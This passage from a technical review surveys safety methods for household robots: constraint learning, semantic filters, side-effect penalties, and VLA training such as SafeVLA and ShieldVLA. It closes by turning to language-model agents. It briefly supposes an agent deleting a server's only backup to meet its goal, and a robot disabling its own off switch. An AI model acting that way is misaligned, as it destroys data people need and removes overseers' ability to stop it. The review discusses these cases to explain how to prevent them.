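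Kim and colleagues prove that one of the cost functions the algorithm finds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. As the algorithm runs more rounds, the amount by which this policy's true cost exceeds the expert's shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the cost functions the algorithm can choose from. If these describe only positions on the floor, the algorithm can't learn a rule about cords.

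### Why one task is not enough

With a single task, the algorithm can easily arrive at a useless constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues explain that training usually rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so the learner occasionally visits every reachable state. The algorithm can then widen the gap between the learner and the expert by assigning a cost to any state the expert never visited.

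Suppose the kitchen floor has 100 squares and the expert's delivery route covers 15 of them. The algorithm may forbid the other 85, even though only one of them holds the vase. The robot could then still deliver cups, but it would have no permitted path to the sink.

Demonstrations of several tasks rule out most of these false prohibitions. If the expert also carries plates to the sink, fetches a towel and waters the plants, those trips might cover 70 squares. Kim and colleagues consider only cost functions under which every demonstrated task is safe, so at most 30 squares can be forbidden. They also add up the differences over all the tasks before choosing a cost function. If crossing a square would help with many kinds of task but no expert crosses it, that square is probably forbidden.

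Identifying the constraint exactly would take far more evidence. Kim and colleagues prove that it's possible with as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, provided that the constraint affects what each expert does. Even for a toy kitchen with 1,000 states and 10 actions, that would be 10,000 experts. A weaker result requires only a random sample of tasks and guarantees that a robot using the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the experts on average over tasks of the same kind. The robot could still be unsafe on rare errands, just as a robot that is safe on average over episodes could still occasionally scald someone.

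### Ants in a maze

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In one task the experts kept below a speed limit, and in another they stayed on one side of a diagonal line. The algorithm recovered both limits, but the researchers had made this easier by specifying which variable mattered and that the limit was a straight line. When they added random noise to the experts' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact limit. The resulting policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was equally safe.

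The maze experiment better tests the argument for learning constraints from several tasks. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step there incurred a cost of 1, which the learner never observed. The experts walked around the walls to reach ten different goals. A network trained on one goal learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed, as did taking their maximum. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

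The experts in these experiments were programs that Kim and colleagues had trained with the true constraint, and all ten tasks took place in the same maze. Constraints would be harder to learn from a family. If someone always walked around a rug out of habit, the robot would learn that rugs are dangerous. People also do things that a robot should not copy, such as carrying hot tea past an excited dog, because the robot reacts more slowly and cannot hold a cup level as easily.

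In the same year, David Lindner and colleagues published a more cautious method that doesn't need the reward. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, so the robot may only mix the demonstrated ways of acting. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot can do very badly at a new task. Their own method permits more, but it depends on experts who had a reason to go near each danger and turned away from it. Ordinary demonstrations wouldn't include a danger such as a grandmother's pill case when a toddler is visiting.

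### Rules from language and vision models

Large language models are trained on text about pill cases, toddlers and microwaves, so designers can use them to identify what might be dangerous in a scene without waiting for a demonstration. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses this idea in a *semantic safety filter*, which limits a robot's motion according to what the objects are as well as where they are. Tsai and colleagues describe trials on a real arm in which the filter restricted motion differently when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. In a kitchen, the filter stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

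The quality of such rules depends on how well the models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to measure this. A model receives a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and judges whether an instruction is desirable there. The researchers compare its answers with people's. They also repeat the test with a *constitution*, a short set of written rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, to see whether the rules bring its answers closer to people's.

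The second version of the benchmark, by Jindal and colleagues, contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that come with a limit on what the robot may do. They tested the leading models of September 2025. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options correctly 92.3% of the time on average. Judging the effect of an action was harder, with a best score of 74% for whether it would make an injury more or less likely and 66% for how severe the remaining danger would be.

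The models were less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower on video, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. The models also had to identify the last moment in each video when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

In the image test, a model might be given its robot's lifting limits, such as 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and then have to point at the objects the robot may pick up. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers included at least one forbidden object. A model that pointed at nothing would score perfectly, so this number means little without a measure of usefulness. Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 examples in which it listed every object, marked each as permitted or forbidden, and only then answered. This model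 broke the limits less often than any other model, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy.

A model can also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several tests of this in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, agents refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that perceived hazards well refused almost nothing. In a third test, IS-Bench, instructing agents to reason about safety step by step made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. A constraint derived from a model's knowledge therefore needs a separate mechanism, such as a filter, to enforce it, because the model that wrote the rule may not follow it.

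### The latest version of ASIMOV

Those models are at least a year old. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a new version called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model while it directs a robot. In this arrangement a reasoning model plans the task and hands each movement to a separate vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities that the benchmark covers:

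- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
- stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- withholding tasks that the vision-language-action model can't do or has not trained for;
- asking a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newest reasoning model is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They say it halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. Stopping a robot is closer to what a household needs than answering a multiple-choice question about injuries, because the model has to act on its judgement in time.

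These are the developer's claims about its own product, and the same announcement reports an average error of 0.96 seconds when the model had to find the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. At a pouring rate of 50 ml per second, that is nearly 50 ml of hot coffee. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A home where a robot carries hot drinks arguably fits that description.

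### From a picture to a barrier

CORE, the system whose failures Tsai and colleagues cite, connects a model's knowledge to the control barrier functions described earlier. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give the robot only a general instruction to behave safely, without a map or a list of hazards. The system then works in three stages.

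1. *Reasoning.* A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules in a fixed format. Each rule joins an object to one of four spatial words: "on", "near", "around" or "between". For example, "on the floor" may be safe and "around the wet-floor sign" unsafe.
2. *Grounding.* Another network finds these objects in the image. The software marks the safe and unsafe pixels and uses depth measurements to project them onto a floor grid with 20 cm squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
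3. *Enforcement.* The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and the filter changes the robot's velocity as little as possible to keep it inside.

Ravichandran and colleagues first ran 60 trials in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller was steering it somewhere it should not go, such as past a line of traffic cones. A filter that avoided only physical obstacles prevented none of these 30 violations, while CORE prevented 28.

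For comparison, a language model wrote the rules before the robot entered the building, using the same instructions about spatial words. The robot then avoided only 5 of the 30 violations, because generic rules such as "avoid hazard indicators" worked only where the danger had a prominent sign. When the researchers supplied the correct rules themselves, the filter prevented 29. A person who knew the building would have written a better list, but a manufacturer can't visit every home before writing the rules.

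They then ran 30 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. CORE succeeded in 26. It failed to prevent 2 of the 15 violations, and in 2 of the 15 harmless tasks it did not let the robot do what it should have done. In one failure, the vision-language model wrote a rule that was too strict. In the others, the system misidentified an object or put a boundary in the wrong place. (The published shares, 3.9% for misreading the scene and 9.0% for misplacing a boundary, do not correspond exactly to whole trials.)

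None of the failures came from enforcement, so better perception would probably have helped a great deal, and better control theory little. However, 30 trials without an enforcement failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, by the same calculation as in the vase test. The robot also moved slowly and carried nothing, so the trials did not test hard braking or carrying hot liquids.

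The system's slowness is another weakness. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds to process each image, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about two metres in that time. In two simulated trials, the model missed a hazard at the critical moment and wrote the correct rule too late. CORE's safety proof assumes that the system recognises each unsafe area before the robot enters it. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, using an error rate measured on 100 images from their own test sites. That figure is useful for a research robot, but it would still allow an average of up to two unsafe journeys a day for a robot that makes twenty.

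CORE's four spatial words also limit what it can express. They all describe regions of space, which suits a robot that only walks around. But a region can't represent the fact that moving a lamp will also move a pitcher if the lamp's cord passes through the pitcher's handle.

Rules based on the current image can also disappear too soon, because a dirty cloth may look clean. Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on such a cloth to last until the robot has evidence that the dirt is gone. They don't count a task record marked "cleaned" as evidence.

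### A general dislike of side effects

A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward did not account for. Some researchers have tried to discourage all large side effects at once, so that nobody has to demonstrate or describe each one. They measure how much an action changes what is possible afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, counts as a larger change than stepping to the left, which rules out almost nothing, because it rules out every future in which that vase is intact.

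Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability* in 2018. It compares the current state x with a baseline state b, which represents how things would be without the robot's interference:

penalty = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed, so a state that has become slower to reach also adds a little to the penalty. The "max" makes the penalty count only losses in reachability, not gains.

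Suppose the robot can stand on any of 10 squares and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 20. Afterwards it can reach only the 10 with a broken vase, so the simple penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Moving to another square has a penalty of 0, because the robot can move back. The agent's reward becomes r − β × penalty, where β is a weight the designer chooses.

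With a second vase there are 40 states. Breaking one vase still brings a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both brings 0.75. A rule based only on whether the robot could restore the original room would give both cases the same penalty, so after one accident the robot would have no reason to protect the other vase. Relative reachability preserves some reason, but each further breakage halves the number of reachable states and so adds half as much penalty as the last, with the tenth adding only about 0.001.

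Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) in 2019. Instead of counting states, it gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the agent's expected return on goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) so that its size doesn't depend on the units of the goals, then multiplies it by a weight β and subtracts the result from the reward.

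Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: keeping a vase on the stand, standing at the window and putting a cup in the sink. If the robot waits, it could expect returns of 10, 8 and 6 on them.

| Action | Vase on stand | At the window | Cup in sink | Total change | Divided by 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive around the vase | 10 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Drive through the vase | 0 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 0.425 |

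Although one of these goals mentions the vase, the goals may not need to be written with it in mind. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals could work in small grid environments, because an irreversible accident tends to affect many goals at once. But if none of the goals depends on the vase, AUP doesn't protect it.

AUP also differs from relative reachability in penalising gains. A robot that disabled its own off switch could achieve more of its auxiliary goals, and AUP would penalise this heavily because it uses the absolute value of the change. For the same reason, it discourages harmless gains, such as unlocking a cupboard the owner wants open.

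Both measures can detect the accident with the lamp, which a cost on contact misses. A side-effect penalty records the broken pitcher however it broke, as long as the robot's state includes the pitcher. But the penalty can't prevent the first such accident unless the robot can also predict it.

### Compared with what?

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, and each of the obvious choices can cause bad behaviour.

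The designer could use the room's starting state as the baseline for measuring changes. The robot is then penalized for changes that others make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot stops a person from eating sushi on a conveyor belt. A home robot might similarly stop people from eating biscuits.

A designer can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is not penalised for it. But the robot may then undo its own good work. In another example by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and the robot is penalised for it. The robot can avoid the penalty by putting the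 vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the robot's current state. AUP also uses this baseline. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a ball that the robot has set rolling towards the vase, the algorithm has to predict what would happen next both if the robot acts and if it does nothing.

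This baseline also removes the robot's reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the robot opens the front door to take out the rubbish, and the wind will eventually blow over the vase. The robot is penalised when it opens the door. Doing nothing then leaves the door open, so the robot avoids no further penalty by closing it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the robot is halfway through lifting a full pan.

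### Changes that people want

The robot cannot learn from any choice of baseline which changes its owner wants. In a world with one vase and one egg, breaking either halves the number of reachable states, so relative reachability assigns each a penalty of 0.5, which is multiplied by a weight β. Suppose the robot gains 6 by driving through the vase and 10 by making an omelette. To protect the vase, 0.5β must be greater than 6, and to permit the omelette it must be less than 10, so any β between 12 and 20 works. If the omelette earns only 5, no β can do both, and the robot will either break the vase or not make the omelette.

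Exempting eggs would again require a list of permitted changes, as a rule against irreversible actions does. A side-effect measure could also serve as the cost in a constrained problem, with a limit replacing the weight β. The designer would not have to search for a weight, but the vase and the egg would still count equally toward the limit.

Researchers have tested both methods mostly in artificial environments. The original experiments used grids small enough for a computer to work out what the robot could still reach or achieve. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a larger game whose patterns of living cells are easy to disrupt. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. None of these experiments involved a physical robot, and a real home has far too many states to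 count.

The measures also give little information about how bad a change is for people. A scald heals, and it barely affects what the robot can do next, so AUP may assign it a smaller penalty than a locked door. A household would still need a separate cost for injuries, with its own limit.

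## What constrained training has achieved in household robots

Most training experiments described so far used small networks that learned one task from scratch. A household robot that follows spoken or written requests is more likely to run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which has already learned many tasks by imitating people. Imitation teaches the model what to do but not which other actions would cause harm. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to train these models further with safety costs. SafeDojo does this inside a video world model, while SafeVLA and ShieldVLA use simulated robots that move through rooms and handle objects.

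### SafeVLA's hazards and simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, gave a mobile robot with an arm three kinds of task: finding an object somewhere in a home, picking one up from a surface in front of it, and fetching, which combines the two. They defined five kinds of hazard:

- *Corners.* The robot gets stuck in a narrow space or hits things there repeatedly.
- *Blind spots.* It hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
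- *Fragile collections.* It damages fragile objects near the one it is handling.
- *Critical points.* It makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table, even if it acts on the object only indirectly.
- *Dangerous equipment.* It touches something it should always avoid, such as a hot stove or exposed wiring.

Zhang and colleagues used 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 digital objects to bring out as much unsafe behaviour as possible. Some hazards arose often in these homes, and others were built into particular scenes. The *SafeVLA* project page describes how robots without safety training behaved there. One knocked over all the fragile items around a spray bottle. Another pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered some billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm, but still completed its task of picking up a bowl.

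Software in the simulator turns these hazards into costs. Each step in which the robot touches a stove has a cost of 1. Identifying a blind-spot collision requires knowing what the robot saw earlier, so the software checks a whole sequence of steps and assigns a cost of 1 to the last one. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to assign blame to the earlier steps, where the robot may have made the actual mistake.

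Zhang and colleagues then train the policy with the Lagrangian method, using a separate limit and multiplier for each cost. (The training formula in the paper omits the limits. Read literally, it would allow no cost at all, so it is probably shorthand.)

### Six times less cost

The main comparison is with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains a VLA model by reinforcement for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
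|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Picking up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Fetching | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell from 62.8 to 10.3, the 83.58% reduction that Zhang and colleagues report. Their 3.85% improvement in success is relative; the average success rate rose by about three percentage points, from 78% to 81%.

FLaRe must therefore not have learned the best possible policy, perhaps because collisions interfered with its tasks. FLaRe-RS, a variant that appears to use a safety penalty in the reward, did worse than SafeVLA on every task. On fetching, it had a cost of 18.2 and succeeded only 45% of the time.

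The remaining cost is high for a home. A robot that fetched twenty things a day at SafeVLA's rate would accumulate a daily cost of about 160. We can't tell from this total how much damage it would do, because scraping a door frame for one step and knocking over a glass each add 1.

SafeVLA did especially well when the robot could not complete its task. In these extreme cases, the project page gives an average safety cost of 2.2 for SafeVLA and 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept struggling against obstacles. This matters in homes, where a robot will often receive requests it can't carry out and should at least fail without breaking anything.

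SafeVLA's own developers produced all these figures in a simulator. Hu and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, object that such training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a limit once the robot is working. The cost of 8.1 per fetch supports their objection. But a robot can have both safety training and a filter, and a policy that rarely proposes dangerous actions leaves the filter less to correct.

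### ShieldVLA's critic and gate

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) raises a different objection to SafeVLA. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost in every state, so the policy keeps trading reward against cost even when no danger is nearby. The paper argues that this can make a robot too cautious in some places while it still causes accidents in others. Earlier work used reachability to filter actions at run time, and *ShieldVLA* uses it to decide what the policy should learn from in each state.

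They train a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative in a violation. The critic's value for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), the best available Q in the next state }

If the next state is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible ones. As in the earlier reachability calculation, the "min" gives the worst future margin.

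Suppose the robot is rolling towards the vase too fast to stop. Its margin is 0.5 m now, and whatever it does, the margin will be 0.2 m after one step and −0.1 m after two, where it stays. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

- in the violation: −0.1
- one step earlier: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.097
- now: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (−0.097) = −0.091

The value is already negative, although the robot is still half a metre inside the limit. With γ = 0.5, the value would still be positive (+0.05) one step before the violation, so the value from a critic with a low γ would turn negative too late to prevent it.

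During training, the policy learns from the task reward alone in states where the critic's Q is above a small threshold δ, just as it would without safety training. In all other states, it learns only to choose actions with a higher Q. A multiplier that rises and falls with the measured cost sets the strength of these safety updates, but it has no effect on learning in states where Q is above δ.

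The critic needs a margin for every camera image, and labelling millions of images by hand isn't practical. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters score each image instead. For navigation, it answers five questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and each answer has a weight:

- How close is the nearest obstacle? (5)
- Is the robot heading towards an obstacle? (4)
- Is it touching one? (5)
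- How much of the obstacle is hidden? (2)
- How much room is there to manoeuvre? (3)

The weighted sum measures the danger. The only other safety information is whether anything unsafe happened during each episode. A standard statistical fit uses this information to convert the sums into margins, which are positive for images that look like those from safe episodes. After training, the robot runs only the policy, without the scoring model or the critic.

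### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations. The first environment below uses a small controller rather than a full VLA model. The two home tasks come from SafeVLA's benchmark.

| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
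| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Finding, in homes | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching, in homes | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report that the average success rate is 13 percentage points higher and that cost is 57% lower on average. The 57% figure is right only if the simple car's cost was zero, as their text states, but their table lists it as 1.30, which makes the average reduction about 47%. In the two home tasks, the reductions are 21% and 39%.

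These figures also come from the developers, and none of the five environments involved a physical robot. Tayal and Nambi say that using a real robot would require recalibrating the image scores and setting a new threshold for the gate. They make no formal safety claim, because both the critic and the scores can be wrong.

The rival team measured costs for SafeVLA close to those in the original paper (1.82 versus 1.85 for finding, 8.98 versus 8.08 for fetching), which roughly confirms that result. But under their stricter definition of success, they counted only 59% of finding runs and 34% of fetching runs as successes, compared with 86.5% and 63.7% in the original. If the robots reached their goals equally often in both studies, about a third of the searches and nearly half of the fetches that the original paper counted as successes included a violation.

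### Which part of ShieldVLA helps

In one experiment with the small wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi tested the critic without the gate. They used the critic and the image scores as a penalty in every state, as a Lagrangian method would.

| Method | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA's critic as a gate | 54% | 6.9 |

The critic and the scores account for most of the drop in cost, and the gate accounts for all of the gain in success. This supports the argument that penalizing a robot in every state makes it too cautious, though the evidence comes from only one environment.

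The benefit of the image scores is less clear. Replacing them with a plain collision signal cut the wheeled robot's success rate from 54% to 31%, but also cut its cost from 6.9 to 2.8. On fetching, the plain signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60% and the cost from 5.5 to 7.1. The image scores improved both measures only on finding.

The scoring model is also poor at judging the hardest images, those from just before contact. With the five questions above, it rated an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 61% after a larger model suggested two more questions. A smaller scoring model did no better than guessing with the original five because it gave every question the same answer.

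Yet the policy trained with the smaller model's scores did about as well, with 56% success and a cost of 7.6. The training may tolerate inaccurate scores, or the task may have been too easy to need accurate ones, since the arena contained only one obstacle and two coloured balls to drive to. Inaccurate scores might matter more in a living room with a hundred objects.

With unfamiliar colours and lighting, the wheeled robot's cost rose from 14.6 to nearly 23 under SafeVLA but stayed between 5.7 and 10.7 under ShieldVLA. Tayal and Nambi explain that the critic becomes more conservative when images look strange, so the gate steers the robot into recovery sooner. This explanation is hard to accept because the gate is used only during training, not in the finished robot.

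### LIBERO-Safety

Two benchmarks from June 2026 show more broadly how safely current VLA models behave without constrained training. Neither included SafeVLA or ShieldVLA, so they don't independently test constrained training.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLA models on simulated tabletop tasks after training them to imitate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Any violation ended the run and counted as a failure. The best model overall was π0.5, the policy that AEGIS and KNOWS protected in the filter experiments. The table shows its success rates. Level 2 introduces objects, poses or wording absent from the demonstrations.

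| Type of task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Working with a simulated person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Avoiding objects on the table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55% | 59% | 51% |

Most of the failures that Cui and colleagues examined happened without a collision. In the last group at level 2, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs, collided in 10%, and failed without colliding in about 39%. The arm swung back and forth until time ran out, folded itself into a position it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong bowl. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided, so most of these tasks were possible.

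More safe demonstrations helped only a little. Training π0.5 on 500 per task instead of 50 reduced its collisions in that group by about a fifth, from 12.7% to 10%, and raised its success from 48.9% to 51.3%. SafeVLA achieved a much larger improvement by letting the robot make mistakes in simulation and counting them. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that has seen only safe behaviour has had little chance to learn what makes other behaviour unsafe.

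Cui and colleagues also tested two other models, which reason about scenes but don't control the robot, by giving them pictures paired with dangerous requests. One refused 80% of openly malicious requests but only 20% of those that disguised the danger. The other refused 56% of the openly malicious requests and 36% of the disguised ones. The scores cover only hazardous requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

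### ForesightSafety-VLA

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts every run into four outcomes, because a single success rate doesn't show whether a robot that failed also did damage. Its 66 simulated scenarios cover five physical hazards: too much force, heat, too little clearance, two robot arms coming too close to each other, and steps in the wrong order. These are the average results for the four models it scored in full.

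| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

Even the best of these models broke a safety rule in 21% of runs. Heat was the hardest hazard; OpenVLA-OFT completed those tasks safely in 35% of runs and ACT in 12%.

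Lyu and colleagues also penalize the robot for coming close to a limit without crossing it, and measure how long it stays there. In one run, a robot lifted a pot as required, but spent 62% of the run too close to a hazard or past a limit. It crossed the clearance limit only briefly and never crossed the heat limit, but its arm spent about 40% of the run in the warning zone around the hot area. A count of violations would not have included this time, when a small error in a real kitchen could have caused a burn.

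The two benchmarks rank the models differently. OpenVLA-OFT beat an older model, π0, in 11 of the 12 combinations of task type and level in LIBERO-Safety, often by a wide margin. But π0 did better in a smaller test by Lyu and colleagues with ten scenarios. The results evidently depend on the simulated robot and on how each team trained the models, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how safe a robot would be in a home.

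### Capability and constraints

In ForesightSafety-VLA, the more capable models were also safer. An eighth of OpenVLA-OFT's successes were unsafe, compared with three eighths of ACT's. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a model's perception and motor control, and that designers should improve these abilities instead of relying only on filters.

This is plausible for hazards such as heat, where the robot must judge distances precisely. But none of the four models in the comparison had been trained to reduce cost, so we can't tell from the results how much such training would add. Comparing SafeVLA with FLaRe is a better test. Their success rates differ by only about three points, but FLaRe's cost is six times as high, so robots with similar success rates can do very different amounts of damage.

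### Three ways to lose protection

Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot can lose its protection even when each of its parts works as designed. The robot may misread the context and enforce the wrong constraint, forget an earlier event, or detect the danger only when no safe response is left. Their position paper relies largely on hypothetical cases, so each of these failures is worth checking against the experiments.

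The evidence that robots misread context is strong. Such misreading caused CORE's remaining failures on a physical robot. Lyu and colleagues found that changes to the scene layout or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. In LIBERO-Safety, moving the objects raised π0.5's collision rate in one group of tasks from 2.7% to 6.3%.

SafeVLA partly solves the problem of the lamp and the pitcher. Its rule on critical points counts objects that fall as an indirect result of the robot's actions, so it would count the broken pitcher. But the robot could learn from this only if the simulated homes had cords that can catch on handles. ShieldVLA's five navigation questions would not help, because they concern the robot's own distance from obstacles and would indicate little danger while the cord tightened.

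Failures caused by forgotten history are harder to assess because these experiments hardly test for them. SafeVLA's blind-spot cases require the robot to remember an obstacle, but only briefly. According to Tayal and Nambi, the network that both methods use on the home tasks takes in the last 100 steps, while an episode can last 600. A hazard seen at step 50 has therefore dropped out of the input by step 151. ShieldVLA's scoring model evaluates one image at a time, so it can't distinguish a clean cloth from a dirty one that looks clean.

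Rules about the order of steps were the easiest of the five hazards in ForesightSafety-VLA. These rules apply within one task, such as opening a container before putting something in it, so the result doesn't show whether models remember restrictions that outlast a task. Tsai and colleagues are worried about these longer-lasting restrictions. They propose a test in which a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and is later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. They would keep the final scene the same, vary whether the robot had finished cleaning the cloth, and measure the paint on the chair. None of the four sets of results above includes a test like this.

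ShieldVLA most directly addresses the problem of a robot running out of safe actions, since its critic learns to recognise states from which an accident is unavoidable. The policy can learn to avoid these states, but the finished robot doesn't include the critic, so it can't use it to detect when it has entered one. SafeVLA's low safety cost in extreme cases shows that a robot can learn to give up safely when it is stuck against furniture. Stopping is usually enough there, but it may not be for a robot carrying an open container of water.

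A related problem is that some arms folded into positions they couldn't leave. LIBERO-Safety counts such a run as a failure without a collision, and the simulator then resets the scene. A home has no reset, so a stuck arm might still be holding a full cup over somebody's lap.

The three descriptions are a useful list of what a safety system can overlook, but many of the failures in the benchmarks don't fit any of them well. A robot may recognise the hot pan, remember it and have plenty of room to avoid it, and still pass too close because its movements are imprecise.

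### The scope of ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots. According to Tsai and colleagues, it covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, during intended and reasonably foreseeable use.

The experiments cover people, animals and property unevenly. SafeVLA's five hazards mainly involve property and the robot getting stuck. ForesightSafety-VLA's five physical hazards have no separate category for people, although too much force or heat could injure someone. LIBERO-Safety includes simulated people and hands, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't capture how unpredictably people behave. None of these lists has a category for animals.

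A robot could do well on all of these tests without anyone having checked what it does when a dog runs under it or a toddler grabs its arm, both of which are foreseeable in an ordinary home.

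## Language-model agents acting on live computer systems

When OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, it named robotics and internet-based tasks as work for which agents would have to be safe even while learning. By 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models to work on computers for hours or days at a time. A *language-model agent* writes a command, other software carries it out, and the agent reads the result and writes the next command.

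Suppose a language-model agent has to free up space on a company's server. Its policy is the language model, its state is all the text it has read and written so far, and its reward is 1 if the disk has enough room at the end. The quickest solution may be to delete a large folder that holds the only backup of the customer records. The reward doesn't depend on the backup, just as the robot's reward didn't depend on the vase. A designer could assign costs to deleting data that someone needs, entering a system without permission, or breaking an instruction.

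Nobody can list a language-model agent's states or actions in advance. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tool use as a series of decisions over a growing text, and notes that the set of actions is unbounded because the agent can write anything into a command. Even a 20-character command drawn from a set of 100 characters has 10⁴⁰ possible forms. The algorithm that protected a robot from the staircase examined every state, which is infeasible here.

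The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on facts that don't appear in its text. Deleting the folder, for example, does little damage if a second backup exists. The lamp and the pitcher posed a similar problem, but a robot could look for the cord from another side, whereas a server owner's permission may not be recorded anywhere the agent can look.

### Safe RLHF

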